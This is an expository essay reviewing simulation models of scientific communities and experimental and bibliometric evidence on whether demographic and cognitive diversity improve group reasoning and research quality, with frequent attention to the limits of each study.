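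Ulcer treatments differed in effectiveness by far more than a tenth of a percentage point. Symptoms usually returned when patients stopped taking acid-reducing drugs, whereas antibiotics cured most patients permanently. The model suggests that almost any network would have found the better treatment if enough doctors had tried it, so their reluctance to try it mattered more than how widely they shared results.

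Limiting communication is also an odd remedy, because Rosenstock and colleagues found that it helps most where data are already scarce. They would rather have scientists share everything but either keep testing both theories or demand more data before settling on one. Simulations of a related model support the first suggestion. Ring networks did better than complete networks when scientists tried the apparently worse option 5 per cent of the time, but did worse when scientists tried it 35 per cent of the time.

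### Keeping rival theories alive

In 2023 Jingyi Wu and Cailin O'Connor reviewed ways to produce transient diversity in real science. They thought that slowing down communication in general would do more harm than good, but they saw a use for temporary isolation. Four teams that made images of a black hole for the Event Horizon Telescope worked separately, with different methods, before comparing their images. This made mistakes less likely to spread between teams, so the teams could be more confident in their images when these were similar.

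Wu and O'Connor mainly recommended that funding agencies spend most of their money on the most promising theories and a smaller amount on less promising ones. An agency could also use a lottery that gives favoured approaches a better chance. Wu and O'Connor suggested compensating scientists who work on unlikely theories for the risk, since they will probably make fewer discoveries.

In medicine, diversity of belief has an ethical advantage over telling researchers to explore. Doctors should not enrol patients in a trial of a treatment they believe is worse. If doctors sincerely disagree, an agency can fund each of them to test the treatment she prefers. The community can then compare both treatments without asking anyone to act against her judgement.

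Some scientists may be able to keep more than one theory in mind. In *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?*, Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin (2026) simulated agents who hold both the phlogiston and oxygen theories of burning at once. Each agent has beliefs about what would follow if a theory were true, and a separate degree of support for each theory. In one experiment, half the agents observed how much gas a burning solid absorbs, for which both theories initially predicted the same result. The other half observed that the solid gains weight, as the oxygen theory predicts.

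When the agents exchanged only their beliefs about what each theory implies, the gas observers came to favour phlogiston and the weight observers favoured oxygen. When they also shared how strongly they supported each theory, both halves favoured oxygen. Scientists with different evidence may therefore need to tell one another which theory they find more convincing, as well as what each theory predicts. But the agents who saw the decisive evidence in this simulation were right. If they had been misled, as Palmer was, sharing their support could have spread the mistake. Hallgren and colleagues' agents also receive observations whatever they believe, so unlike Zollman's doctors, they cannot stop collecting evidence about a theory.

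### Agents who never change their minds

Zollman's stubborn scientists eventually yield to the evidence. The philosophers Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner studied agents who never do, such as researchers whose employer profits from a particular answer. As Rosenstock and colleagues report, communities with these biased agents did better when they were more connected. One reason is that a doctor in a ring whose neighbour works for a drug company can compare the company's results only with her own and those of one other neighbour, while in a complete network of ten she has nine honest sources, including herself.

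In a later model, Holman and Bruner showed that a company can mislead a field even if every scientist is honest. Fazelpour and Rubin summarise how this works in *Diversity and homophily in group inquiry*. Scientists use various legitimate methods, some of which tend to favour the company's product, and the company funds scientists who already use those methods. The money makes these scientists more productive, so they train more students, and their methods spread. Holman and Bruner's example was a class of drugs for irregular heartbeats. Many researchers judged the drugs by whether they made the heartbeat regular, until a large trial in 1989 found that two of them increased deaths among heart attack survivors.

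The company could choose among methods because the community used a variety of them, which is a form of cognitive diversity. A community with only one good method would not have had this weakness, but it would have had no alternative if that method turned out to be flawed. Funding methods regardless of whose product they favour is better protection than limiting the community to one method.

### Distrust between social groups

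The diversity discussed so far is in beliefs or practice. Fazelpour and Steel, in *Diversity, Trust and Conformity*, used Zollman's model to ask whether demographic diversity could help a group even if all its members reason alike. They divided the agents into two social groups and had them give less weight to results from the other group. With a weight of 0.1, for example, an outsider's 1,000 trials count as 100. The distrust was unjustified, because the agents' starting beliefs did not depend on their social group and the two groups' results were equally reliable.

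In complete networks, moderate distrust between the two social groups made the right consensus more likely. Distrustful communities did better than fully trusting ones even when members gave outsiders' results a weight of only 0.025, but worse when the weight was 0.005. The benefit was largest when the groups were equal in size. Like sparse communication, distrust helps because a misleading result from one group does not immediately persuade the other, whose members keep testing the better option. In a ring, where results already spread slowly, distrust brought little or no benefit and delayed agreement.

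Fazelpour and Steel used success rates of 50 and 50.1 per cent in this simulation, so the benefit may be limited to very hard problems. They accept this and argue that it makes the model more realistic, since real groups also gain most from diversity on complex tasks. They also mention that on such problems a community could do better if all its members gave each other's results somewhat less weight. The benefit therefore comes from caution about others' results, and dividing the community into social groups is only one way to produce that caution.

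### Conformity

People sometimes go along with a group while privately disagreeing with it. In a second simulation, Fazelpour and Steel had agents care about fitting in as well as about success. The value an agent puts on an option is

(1 − *κ*) × *p* + *κ* × *s*,

where *p* is her estimate of the option's success rate and *κ* (kappa) is how much she cares about conforming. The social part, *s*, is the number of people from her own social group who chose the option last time, divided by the number of people in the whole community.

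For example, suppose *κ* is 0.01 and an agent thinks that A succeeds 50 per cent of the time and B 50.8 per cent. She belongs to a uniform community of ten in which everyone, including her, chose A last time. A is worth 0.99 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.505 to her, and B is worth 0.99 × 0.508 = 0.503. She therefore chooses A, even though she thinks B is more likely to succeed, and nobody learns anything about B. If five of the ten belonged to another social group, *s* would be at most 5/10 and A would be worth at most 0.5 to her. She would then choose B, and everyone would see how it performed.

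Conformity made every kind of community less successful. Mixed communities did better than uniform ones when the pressure to conform was slight, and even a single outsider made a difference. They did worse under strong pressure, because each social group tended to settle on its own option and stay with it.

The formula assumes that the mere presence of outsiders weakens the pressure to conform. Fazelpour and Steel based this assumption on laboratory experiments, so the simulation is not independent evidence for it. The simulation adds the prediction that the benefit will turn into harm when people care a great deal about agreeing with their own group.

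People tend to associate with others like themselves, which sociologists call homophily. Fazelpour and Rubin found that homophilic networks generally did better than random ones when agents trusted similar people more, apparently because information spread more slowly. But homophily made conformity more harmful, since agents whose contacts nearly all belong to their own social group face almost the full pressure to agree. They also warn that distrust that helps when everyone talks to everyone may entrench disagreement when social groups mostly keep to themselves. A department could therefore recruit a varied staff and gain little if its members mostly talk and work within their own social groups.

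### When only one group listens

Distrust is often one-sided. A dominant group may ignore what a marginalised group says, while the marginalised group must listen to the dominant one. In *Epistemic Advantage on the Margin*, Wu (2022) simulated this by having dominant agents update their beliefs only on one another's results, while marginalised agents updated on everyone's.

The marginalised group reached the truth more often and sooner than the group that ignored it. This is partly because it had more information, but it also did better than communities in which everybody listened to everybody, except on easy problems. Suppose two hospitals are considering treatment B, and the dominant one ignores the other's results. All the doctors start with a credence of 0.6 in B. B works for four of ten patients at the ignored hospital, so its doctors' credence falls to 0.4 and they give up on B. The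 dominant hospital keeps using B, which then works for seven of its ten patients. The doctors at the ignored hospital see both results, and their credence rises to 0.77. They have learned from experiments that the dominant hospital might not have run if it had listened to them.

The community as a whole reached the truth less often and more slowly than one in which everyone listened. The dominant group learned less because it ignored good evidence. Sometimes it settled permanently on the wrong option while the marginalised group knew the right one. The marginalised group could not stay wrong while the dominant group was right, because it would have kept learning from the dominant group.

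Wu presents this as one way marginalised groups could gain the advantage that standpoint theorists attribute to them. The usual explanations appeal to distinctive experiences, motives or concepts, which her agents lack. Her explanation depends entirely on access to the dominant group's evidence, so it might apply to a black scientist whose colleagues overlook her papers but not to someone who never gets into the profession. If the dominant group kept its results to itself but used everyone else's, it would have the advantage instead.

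Companies often learn from academic papers while keeping many of their own results secret. *Those Who Know Better* (Wu 2023) shows that this can create a prisoner's dilemma for research groups. A group learns most if it alone withholds its results and least if only the others withhold theirs, but if all withhold, they learn less than they would by sharing. Wu and O'Connor therefore proposed requiring companies to publish their research, perhaps after a delay so that they still have a reason to fund it.

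### Distrust and overlapping skills

Fazelpour and Steel left out differences in skill to isolate the effect of demographic diversity. Huang put both kinds of diversity into one model. Nine agents search a ring of 2,000 solutions using different sets of steps, as in Hong and Page's simulation, but they measure each solution's value with some error. If a member of an agent's own social group has already measured a solution, the agent accepts the result. If only outsiders have measured it, the agent measures it again, and the group uses the average.

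Distrust helped groups of similar experts more than groups with varied skills. Together, the similar experts typically had only about six of the twelve possible steps, so they often arrived at the same solutions, and distrust made them check one another's measurements. The varied groups had about eleven steps, and their members arrived at the same solution less often, so they had less to check. The gain from demographic diversity therefore shrank as cognitive diversity grew, which means the benefits of the two did not simply add up.

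Before the bus driver joined, the imaginary blood-pressure team was the kind of group that would gain most from distrust in this model, because its members had different backgrounds but the same training. Distrust might lead them to repeat one another's calculations and find mistakes, but it would not make them think of interviewing a patient.

Huang uses "demographic diversity" loosely for groups whose members do not fully trust one another. Whether a particular mix of people produces such distrust is an empirical question. The model also leaves out the drawbacks of distrust and assumes that repeating measurements uses no resources, so it could not have shown that demographic diversity does harm.

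### Whether anyone should seek distrust

None of these modellers recommends making people distrust one another. Fazelpour and Steel say explicitly that a manager should not stir up distrust between employees from different social groups. Unlike the agents in their model, real people who feel distrusted may leave, which makes the group less diverse, or stop sharing what they know. A manager would also have to find the right amount of distrust, since too much produced the worst results in the model, and that amount depends on the difficulty of the problem and on who talks to whom.

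Wu rejects the idea of ignoring some people's testimony to help them learn more. Doing so would be unjust to them, the community as a whole would learn less, and they might not get credit for what they learned. Her results give the dominant group a selfish reason to start listening, since the group it ignores may already know the answer.

Research groups can get the benefits of distrust without anyone thinking less of a colleague because of her gender or nationality. In Huang's model, the benefit comes from measuring things twice, and a laboratory head can require that for every important result, whoever produced it. In Fazelpour and Steel's first simulation, it comes from not abandoning an option too soon, and a funding agency can keep an option open by paying for a second team to study it.

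These remedies also weaken the case for demographic diversity as a cure for excessive trust, because a uniform group could adopt them too. But a group must first notice that it is too trusting, and people who find one another's conclusions obvious may see no need to check them. If working with people from other backgrounds makes them check without being told to, demographic diversity has a practical advantage over a rule. The models assume this effect, so only studies of real groups can establish whether it occurs.

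## What experiments and publication data show

Psychologists have tested whether people in mixed groups become more careful, usually by randomly assigning volunteers to mixed or uniform groups. Random assignment matters because people who choose to work in mixed groups may differ from people who don't.

### Mock juries

*On Racial Diversity and Group Decision Making* (Sommers, 2006) compared 29 mock juries of six people. Fourteen were all white, and fifteen had four white members and two black members. Most participants were on jury duty at a Michigan courthouse. The jurors watched a half-hour video about the trial of a black man accused of sexual assault, gave a private verdict and then deliberated for up to an hour.

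| Average per jury | Mixed juries | All-white juries |
|---|---|---|
| Length of deliberation | 50.7 minutes | 38.5 minutes |
| Case facts mentioned, out of 46 | 30.5 | 25.9 |
| Factual errors | 4.1 | 7.3 |
| Errors that nobody corrected | 1.4 | 2.4 |

The differences in facts and errors are about 0.8 and 1.2 standard deviations, which is large for a psychology experiment.

Most of the improvement came from the white jurors. On mixed juries, they each raised an average of 5.3 new facts and made 0.7 errors, compared with 4.3 facts and 1.2 errors on all-white juries. Black jurors raised an average of 4.7 facts each. Before anyone had spoken, 34 per cent of white jurors on mixed juries voted guilty in private, compared with 51 per cent on all-white juries. What black jurors knew cannot explain this difference in votes, so the experiment supports the idea that demographic diversity can change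 how people behave without adding any knowledge.

Sommers suspected that white jurors on racially mixed juries were worried about seeming prejudiced, but he had no direct evidence of this. If he was right, the effect may be weaker when the subject has nothing to do with race, as in most of chemistry. The people who coded the discussions could see which juries were mixed, although they did not know what Sommers expected to find. Because nobody could say which verdict was correct, the experiment measured the quality of discussion but not of decisions.

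Amanda Bergold and Margaret Kovera came closer to measuring decisions, in two studies that Bergold describes for SPSP, a society of social psychologists. They showed 433 black and white adults either a strong or a weak case against a defendant. Racially mixed juries discussed the evidence at a more advanced level, but they were no better at telling a strong case from a weak one in their verdicts. The cases may have been easy enough for any jury to tell apart.

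In the second study, 329 students played a game with Monopoly money that made some of them feel richer and more powerful than others. Groups with both kinds of player reasoned at a higher level than groups with only one. Because the game itself created these categories, the benefit can hardly have come from differences in life experience.

*The Effects of Racial Diversity in Citizen Decision-Making Bodies* (Karpowitz, Mendelberg and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger experiment, in which 2,694 people served on 449 mock juries. Each jury had to agree unanimously on how severely to punish a company that had caused an injury. People of colour tended to favour harsher punishments. Jurors of every background privately moved towards harsher punishment when more people of colour sat with them, but the juries' verdicts did not change, the researchers explain in *Is diversifying groups enough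 for minority views to shape decisions?* on the Journal of Politics blog. Jurors with unusual opinions had less influence on the verdict than others, and this disadvantage was about 50 per cent larger for people of colour than for white people.

*Minds, Not Votes* (comradeS, 2026), an AI-written reanalysis, reproduced the main tables exactly. When it accounted for members of the same jury influencing one another, the general pattern held, but one finer comparison between juries did not. There is no correct level of punishment, so the experiment measures influence, not accuracy. It does suggest that a group can fall short of Longino's norm of tempered equality even when everyone has a vote and a veto.

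### Resisting a wrong majority

In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch found that people often agreed with a group about the length of a line when the group was plainly wrong. In 2018 Gaither, Apfelbaum and colleagues adapted his method in *Mere Membership in Racially Diverse Groups Reduces Conformity*. White participants joined groups of four in which the other three members worked for the researchers and regularly recommended clearly inferior applicants for college admission. Participants went along with the others about 30 per cent of the time in all-white groups and 20 per cent of the time in mixed ones, according to *Research Shows When Groups Are Diverse, Individuals Are Less Likely to Go Along*, an article in Entrepreneur by two of the researchers.

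Gaither and colleagues found the same effect online, where participants did not meet, and again in mixed groups that included another white person. Members never discussed the applicants, so better arguments cannot explain why participants in mixed groups resisted conforming. This is good evidence for the assumption in Fazelpour and Steel's second simulation that the presence of outsiders weakens the pressure to conform.

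Resisting a majority is an advantage only when the majority is wrong, as it always was in the trials that counted here. Suppose a biologist disagrees with her colleagues about ten yes-or-no questions, and they are right about seven of them. She will be right seven times if she always gives in, but only three times if she always holds out. Her colleagues may still benefit if she holds out, because they will hear three sound objections she would otherwise have kept to herself. But they benefit only if they can tell these from her seven mistaken ones, and the experiments did not test that.

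### Better preparation and more conflict

Steel and colleagues' account of information elaboration implies that people who expect disagreement will prepare for it. *Cognitive Effects of Racial Diversity*, by Mahoney, Sommers and Warp, reports two experiments that support this. White participants who expected to discuss a race-related topic with a racially mixed group understood the background reading better than those who expected an all-white group.

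Katherine Phillips, Katie Liljenquist and Margaret Neale tested the account in 2009 with a murder mystery that had a right answer. Three members of the same American fraternity or sorority tried to solve it, and a fourth person then joined them, from their own house or another. Groups joined by an outsider named the right suspect 60 per cent of the time, compared with 29 per cent for groups joined by another insider. Groups did better with an outsider even when the outsider brought no new opinion. Insiders who agreed with the outsider against their friends seemed to find this uncomfortable, and the group then examined the disagreement more closely. Yet groups with an outsider were less confident in their answers and thought they had worked together less well.

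Many psychologists expect diversity to harm groups as well as help them, because differences may also lead members to divide the group into "us" and "them", a process called social categorisation. Traylor, Dinh and colleagues looked for both social categorisation and information elaboration in *It's about the process, not the product*, a meta-analysis (a study that combines the results of many others) covering 38,304 teams. They found that demographic diversity is associated with more social categorisation.

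Diversity of values and personality also has drawbacks. *The relationship between team diversity and team performance* (Wallrich, Opara and colleagues, 2024) reviews earlier research, including a 2021 analysis by María Triana and colleagues that combined 94 studies of diversity in personality, values and culture. Teams with more of this diversity had more conflict (a correlation of 0.14) and worked together less well (−0.13), but performed about as well as others (−0.01). A correlation of 0 means no linear relation, and 1 or −1 a perfect one. Longino's argument gives a large role to differences in values, so it is a problem for her followers that these differences are linked to more conflict and worse cooperation, with no measurable gain in performance on average. But unlike a workplace team, which usually has to carry out a plan, a scientific community can disagree for years.

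Discomfort is a poor guide to how well a group is doing. Specht and Crowston (2022), in *Interdisciplinary collaboration from diverse science teams can produce significant outcomes*, studied 22 scientific working groups. The more diverse groups published more papers and received more citations, apparently because their work drew on more disciplines, but their members tended to be less satisfied. Twenty-two groups are too few to say much about causes, but the result agrees with the murder-mystery experiment, in which the groups that did better thought they had done worse. In real research, dissatisfied members may leave.

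How differences overlap may matter as much as how many there are. Researchers say a group has a "fault line" when several differences split it into the same subgroups. If all the chemists in a laboratory are white men and all the biologists are Asian women, an argument about method can easily become a conflict between the two groups. Steel and colleagues list the absence of fault lines among the conditions that researchers think help diverse groups, along with positive attitudes to diversity and relatively equal status among members.

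### A natural experiment in city councils

Most experiments last an hour or two and use strangers. In *Demographic Composition's Impact on Group Communication and Effectiveness*, Duzett (2025) studied groups that work together for years. He looked at close American city council elections between a candidate of the council's most common race and a candidate of another race. When a few votes decide the result, the winner is nearly a matter of chance, so councils where the first candidate narrowly won should otherwise be like those where the second did.

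Duzett used software to analyse the transcripts of 17,045 council meetings. After a candidate from a less common race won, councils spent more time on public comments and infrastructure. The share of negative language rose by 3.9 percentage points, or 66 per cent. It rose by 7.7 points in small councils but only 1.6 points in large ones. The other sitting members later gained 6.7 percentage points in their own elections in large councils, but nothing in small ones.

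Duzett's method provides stronger evidence about cause and effect than comparing mixed and uniform councils would. However, votes measure a council's popularity, and a popular council may still be wrong about what its policies will achieve. Negative language could also be useful criticism. A new member from another racial group may also have different political views, so the method cannot separate the effects of demographic diversity from those of value diversity.

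### The average across many teams

Wallrich and colleagues conducted the largest meta-analysis of diversity and team performance, combining 2,638 results from 615 reports in several languages. The average correlations were positive but tiny. The last column of the table converts each correlation into the chance that the more diverse of two randomly chosen teams performs better, assuming that diversity and performance both follow a bell curve.

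| Kind of diversity | Number of results | Average correlation with performance | Chance that the more diverse team does better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic | 1,105 | 0.014 | 50.4% |
| Cognitive | 747 | 0.020 | 50.6% |
| Job-related | 786 | 0.042 | 51.3% |

Wallrich and colleagues decided in advance to count a correlation as substantial only if it reached 0.1, and all three averages are clearly below that. The average for demographic diversity may also be too high. Significant negative correlations for this kind of diversity appeared in published work only about a third as often as their statistical model predicted, which suggests that some went unpublished.

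Individual results varied much more than the averages suggest. For demographic diversity, Wallrich and colleagues estimate that 80 per cent of true correlations lie between about −0.18 and 0.21. Some diverse teams do noticeably better than uniform ones and others do noticeably worse, but researchers can explain little of this variation. Cognitive and job-related diversity were more positively related to performance when tasks were complex, but demographic diversity was not. Across all kinds of diversity, the correlation was 0.058 for research and development teams and 0.020 for other teams. The correlation was also more positive in countries where people are less accepting of large differences in power. Wallrich and colleagues could not test whether it matters that members feel safe to speak up, because too few studies reported this.

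These results are a serious problem for the claim that a more diverse workforce will perform better. They are less of a problem for arguments about research, because 43 per cent of the data came from top management teams, and a company's success depends on much besides who runs it. The studies also mostly measured "cognitive diversity" as differences in level of education or degree subject. By that measure, two statisticians with opposing views about how to analyse a trial count as identical, and two people who approach every problem in the same way count as diverse if only one of them has a master's degree. Such crude measures would hide much of the benefit of the variety that matters in Hong and Page's model, even if that benefit were large.

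The Blau index, the most common measure of diversity, is the chance that two members drawn at random belong to different categories, if the same person can be drawn twice. A team that is half women scores 0.5, the maximum for two categories, while all-female and all-male teams both score 0. Studies that use the index therefore test what Steel and colleagues call egalitarian diversity, not how far a team departs from the norm in its field.

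Nearly all the studies are correlational. A successful company may find it easier to recruit widely, which would create a correlation even if diversity did nothing. Other differences between companies could also hide a real benefit of diversity. Wallrich and colleagues argue that large effects would still have shown up in the averages, and this seems right for effects common to most teams.

### Mixed-gender teams in science

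Studies of scientific papers have the advantage of examining research itself, and most measure success by citations. In *Gender-Heterogeneous Working Groups Produce Higher Quality Science*, Campbell, Mehtani and colleagues (2013) examined papers by working groups at an American ecology centre. Papers by mixed-gender teams received 34 per cent more citations than those by single-gender teams.

Team size can distort a comparison like this. In a field where 30 per cent of researchers are women, a randomly chosen pair has a 42 per cent chance of being mixed, while a randomly chosen team of eight has a 94 per cent chance. Papers by larger teams receive more citations on average, so papers by mixed teams would too, even if gender made no difference.

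Yang Yang and colleagues dealt with this problem in 2022 by comparing teams of the same size, using 6.6 million medical papers published since 2000. Papers by mixed-gender teams combined earlier work in more unusual ways and, for larger teams, were about 15 per cent more likely to be among the most cited. The advantage persisted when they compared papers by the same researcher, so it does not arise simply because better researchers join mixed teams. But a researcher may assemble a more varied team for her most ambitious project than for a routine one, and the ambitious project would probably be cited more anyway.

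Other results are less favourable. *AI-enhanced collective intelligence* cites a study in which the relation between gender composition and team performance disappeared after the researchers accounted for members' individual abilities. *Revisiting the Effects of Gender Diversity in Small Groups on Divergent Thinking* lists earlier studies of creativity, some of which found benefits, some harms and some no effect.

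### Ethnic diversity and citations

*The preeminence of ethnic diversity in scientific collaboration* (AlShebli, Rahwan and Woon, 2018) compared several kinds of diversity in more than a million papers. Across 24 subfields, average ethnic diversity had a correlation of 0.77 with average citations over five years, higher than for diversity of gender, discipline, institution or career stage. Papers by ethnically diverse teams had 10.6 per cent more citations than matched papers that were otherwise similar. Scientists with ethnically diverse collaborators had 47.7 per cent more citations than similar scientists without them.

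The correlation of 0.77 compares averages for whole subfields, and some subfields may have both international teams and many citations because they are well funded. The results for individual papers are more modest. In medicine, after adjusting for factors such as university ranking and the authors' earlier citations, a team split evenly between two ethnic groups could expect about 1.5 more citations in five years than a team from a single ethnic group. The figure for scientists may partly reflect reverse causation, since famous scientists attract collaborators from all over the world.

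AlShebli and colleagues also found no significant relation between gender diversity and citations in medicine, the field in which Yang and colleagues found an advantage for mixed teams. AlShebli and colleagues measured success by the number of citations, while Yang and colleagues measured it by whether a paper was among the most cited. The result may depend on which measure is used, which is a reason not to rely heavily on either study.

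To isolate the effect of ethnicity, AlShebli and colleagues randomly shuffled authors' ethnicities among papers with the same subfield, year and number of authors. Diverse papers had almost no citation advantage in the shuffled data, so the researchers concluded that ethnic diversity could explain the advantage in the real data. This does not follow, because shuffling also breaks the connection between ethnicity and other causes of citations. For example, rich laboratories might get more citations because of their equipment, and also recruit from many countries. Ethnically diverse papers would then have more citations, and shuffling would remove the difference, even if diversity had no effect.

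Mejia, Elsamani and Kajikawa (2026), in *Disentangling the collaboration premium*, distinguished where authors work from their family origins, as inferred from their names. They examined 139,560 papers in six areas, including AI and quantum research. Depending on the area, papers from international teams with several regional origins were 1.6 to 2.8 times as likely to be among the most-cited 10% as papers from one institution and one origin. Both kinds of diversity were associated with more citations, and the combined advantage remained when they compared teams of equal size. They did not adjust for funding, seniority or institutional prestige.

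Mejia and colleagues treat citations as a measure of attention rather than quality. A paper by authors from Brazil, Germany and Japan may reach people in each author's network who would not otherwise have read it. Mejia and colleagues cite research in which this wider audience explained much more of diverse teams' citation advantage than novelty did. If that is the usual reason, diverse teams are better at spreading their findings, which is useful but does not make the findings more likely to be true.

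Selection into teams begins early in a career. *Gender and racial diversity socialization in science* reports that researchers who had diverse collaborators when they were starting out tend to have them later too, and that advisers and their students tend to share a gender and race. Researchers on mixed teams may therefore have trained in different laboratories from those on uniform teams and learned other useful things there.

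### New ideas that others do not take up

Bas Hofstra and colleagues (2020) studied individual doctoral students rather than teams. *Harassment as a consequence and cause of inequality in academia* puts their sample at about 1.2 million people, nearly everyone who received an American doctorate between 1977 and 2015. Hofstra and colleagues used software to find the first thesis that linked two concepts, then counted how often later theses used the same link. Women and students from ethnic minorities introduced more new links on average, but later theses used each of their links less often.

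Students also introduced more new links if their gender was rare in their discipline. This fits the idea that outsiders notice different things, and suggests that novelty depends partly on being unusual in a field rather than on a fixed way that women think.

A new link between concepts may not be a good idea, and other researchers may be right to ignore it. Hofstra and colleagues found that underrepresented students tended to link concepts that were further apart, which may partly explain why their links were taken up less. The difference in careers is harder to explain this way. According to *Why so Few, Still?*, women had about 5 per cent lower odds of becoming faculty members, and underrepresented minorities 25 per cent lower odds, and these gaps were wider among those whose work had more impact. Some of these researchers may have preferred other careers, but one would expect this pattern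 if universities undervalued their work.

### From teams to whole fields

Even if mixed teams produced better papers, mixed fields might not produce better science. Researchers can cite only so many papers. If mixed teams receive more citations because they draw attention away from other teams, making every team mixed would not change the average number of citations per paper.

A field can also be diverse without any diverse teams. If ten of a field's twenty laboratories were staffed entirely by women and the other ten entirely by men, every team would score zero on the Blau index. But the field would be evenly balanced, and members of each laboratory could criticise the others' assumptions in journals and at conferences. Longino's argument is about communities, so such a field might satisfy it completely. In Zollman's networks, limiting communication between the laboratories might even help.

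### Which premises the data test

The experiments best support the claim that demographic differences change how people behave even when they add no knowledge. In racially mixed groups, white jurors made fewer errors and white participants were less likely to follow a wrong majority. But most of these experiments were done in the United States, and several used tasks related to race. Researchers have not shown that a mixed group of physicists checks its calculations more carefully than a uniform one.

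The usual argument for demographic diversity also assumes that people from different social categories think differently about a subject, and that groups gain from the difference. The theses Hofstra and colleagues studied support the first assumption, as do the differences in the medical topics inventors choose. The second has much weaker support. Correlations between diversity and citations have too many possible explanations, and Wallrich and colleagues' averages rule out a large benefit for teams in general. For value diversity, the re-analyses of the immigration experiment leave it unclear whether researchers' politics affected their estimates at all.

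The data also bear on Longino's requirement of uptake. Dissenters of colour had less influence on mock juries, and other researchers made less use of new ideas from underrepresented students. If such unequal uptake is common in science, studies of existing teams will underestimate what diversity could achieve in a group that listened to everyone equally.

None of this research directly tests whether a diverse community is quicker to find a false assumption its members share, or an explanation nobody has considered. In Sommers's experiment, for example, every juror watched the same video, so none could supply a fact about the case that the others lacked. Because the studies compare groups and rarely record who was right, they also don't test the claim that marginalised people have an epistemic advantage.

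An experiment could come closer by asking teams of epidemiologists to work out from records why patients stopped taking a drug, where the true reason is one that patients know and doctors tend to overlook. Some teams would gain a former patient, some another epidemiologist, and others a written summary of interviews with patients. If teams with a former patient found the reason more often than teams with another epidemiologist, that would support the argument from missing hypotheses. If teams with the summary did as well as those with a former patient, the benefit would come from the information, and the experiment would not have shown that the team needed a patient as a member.
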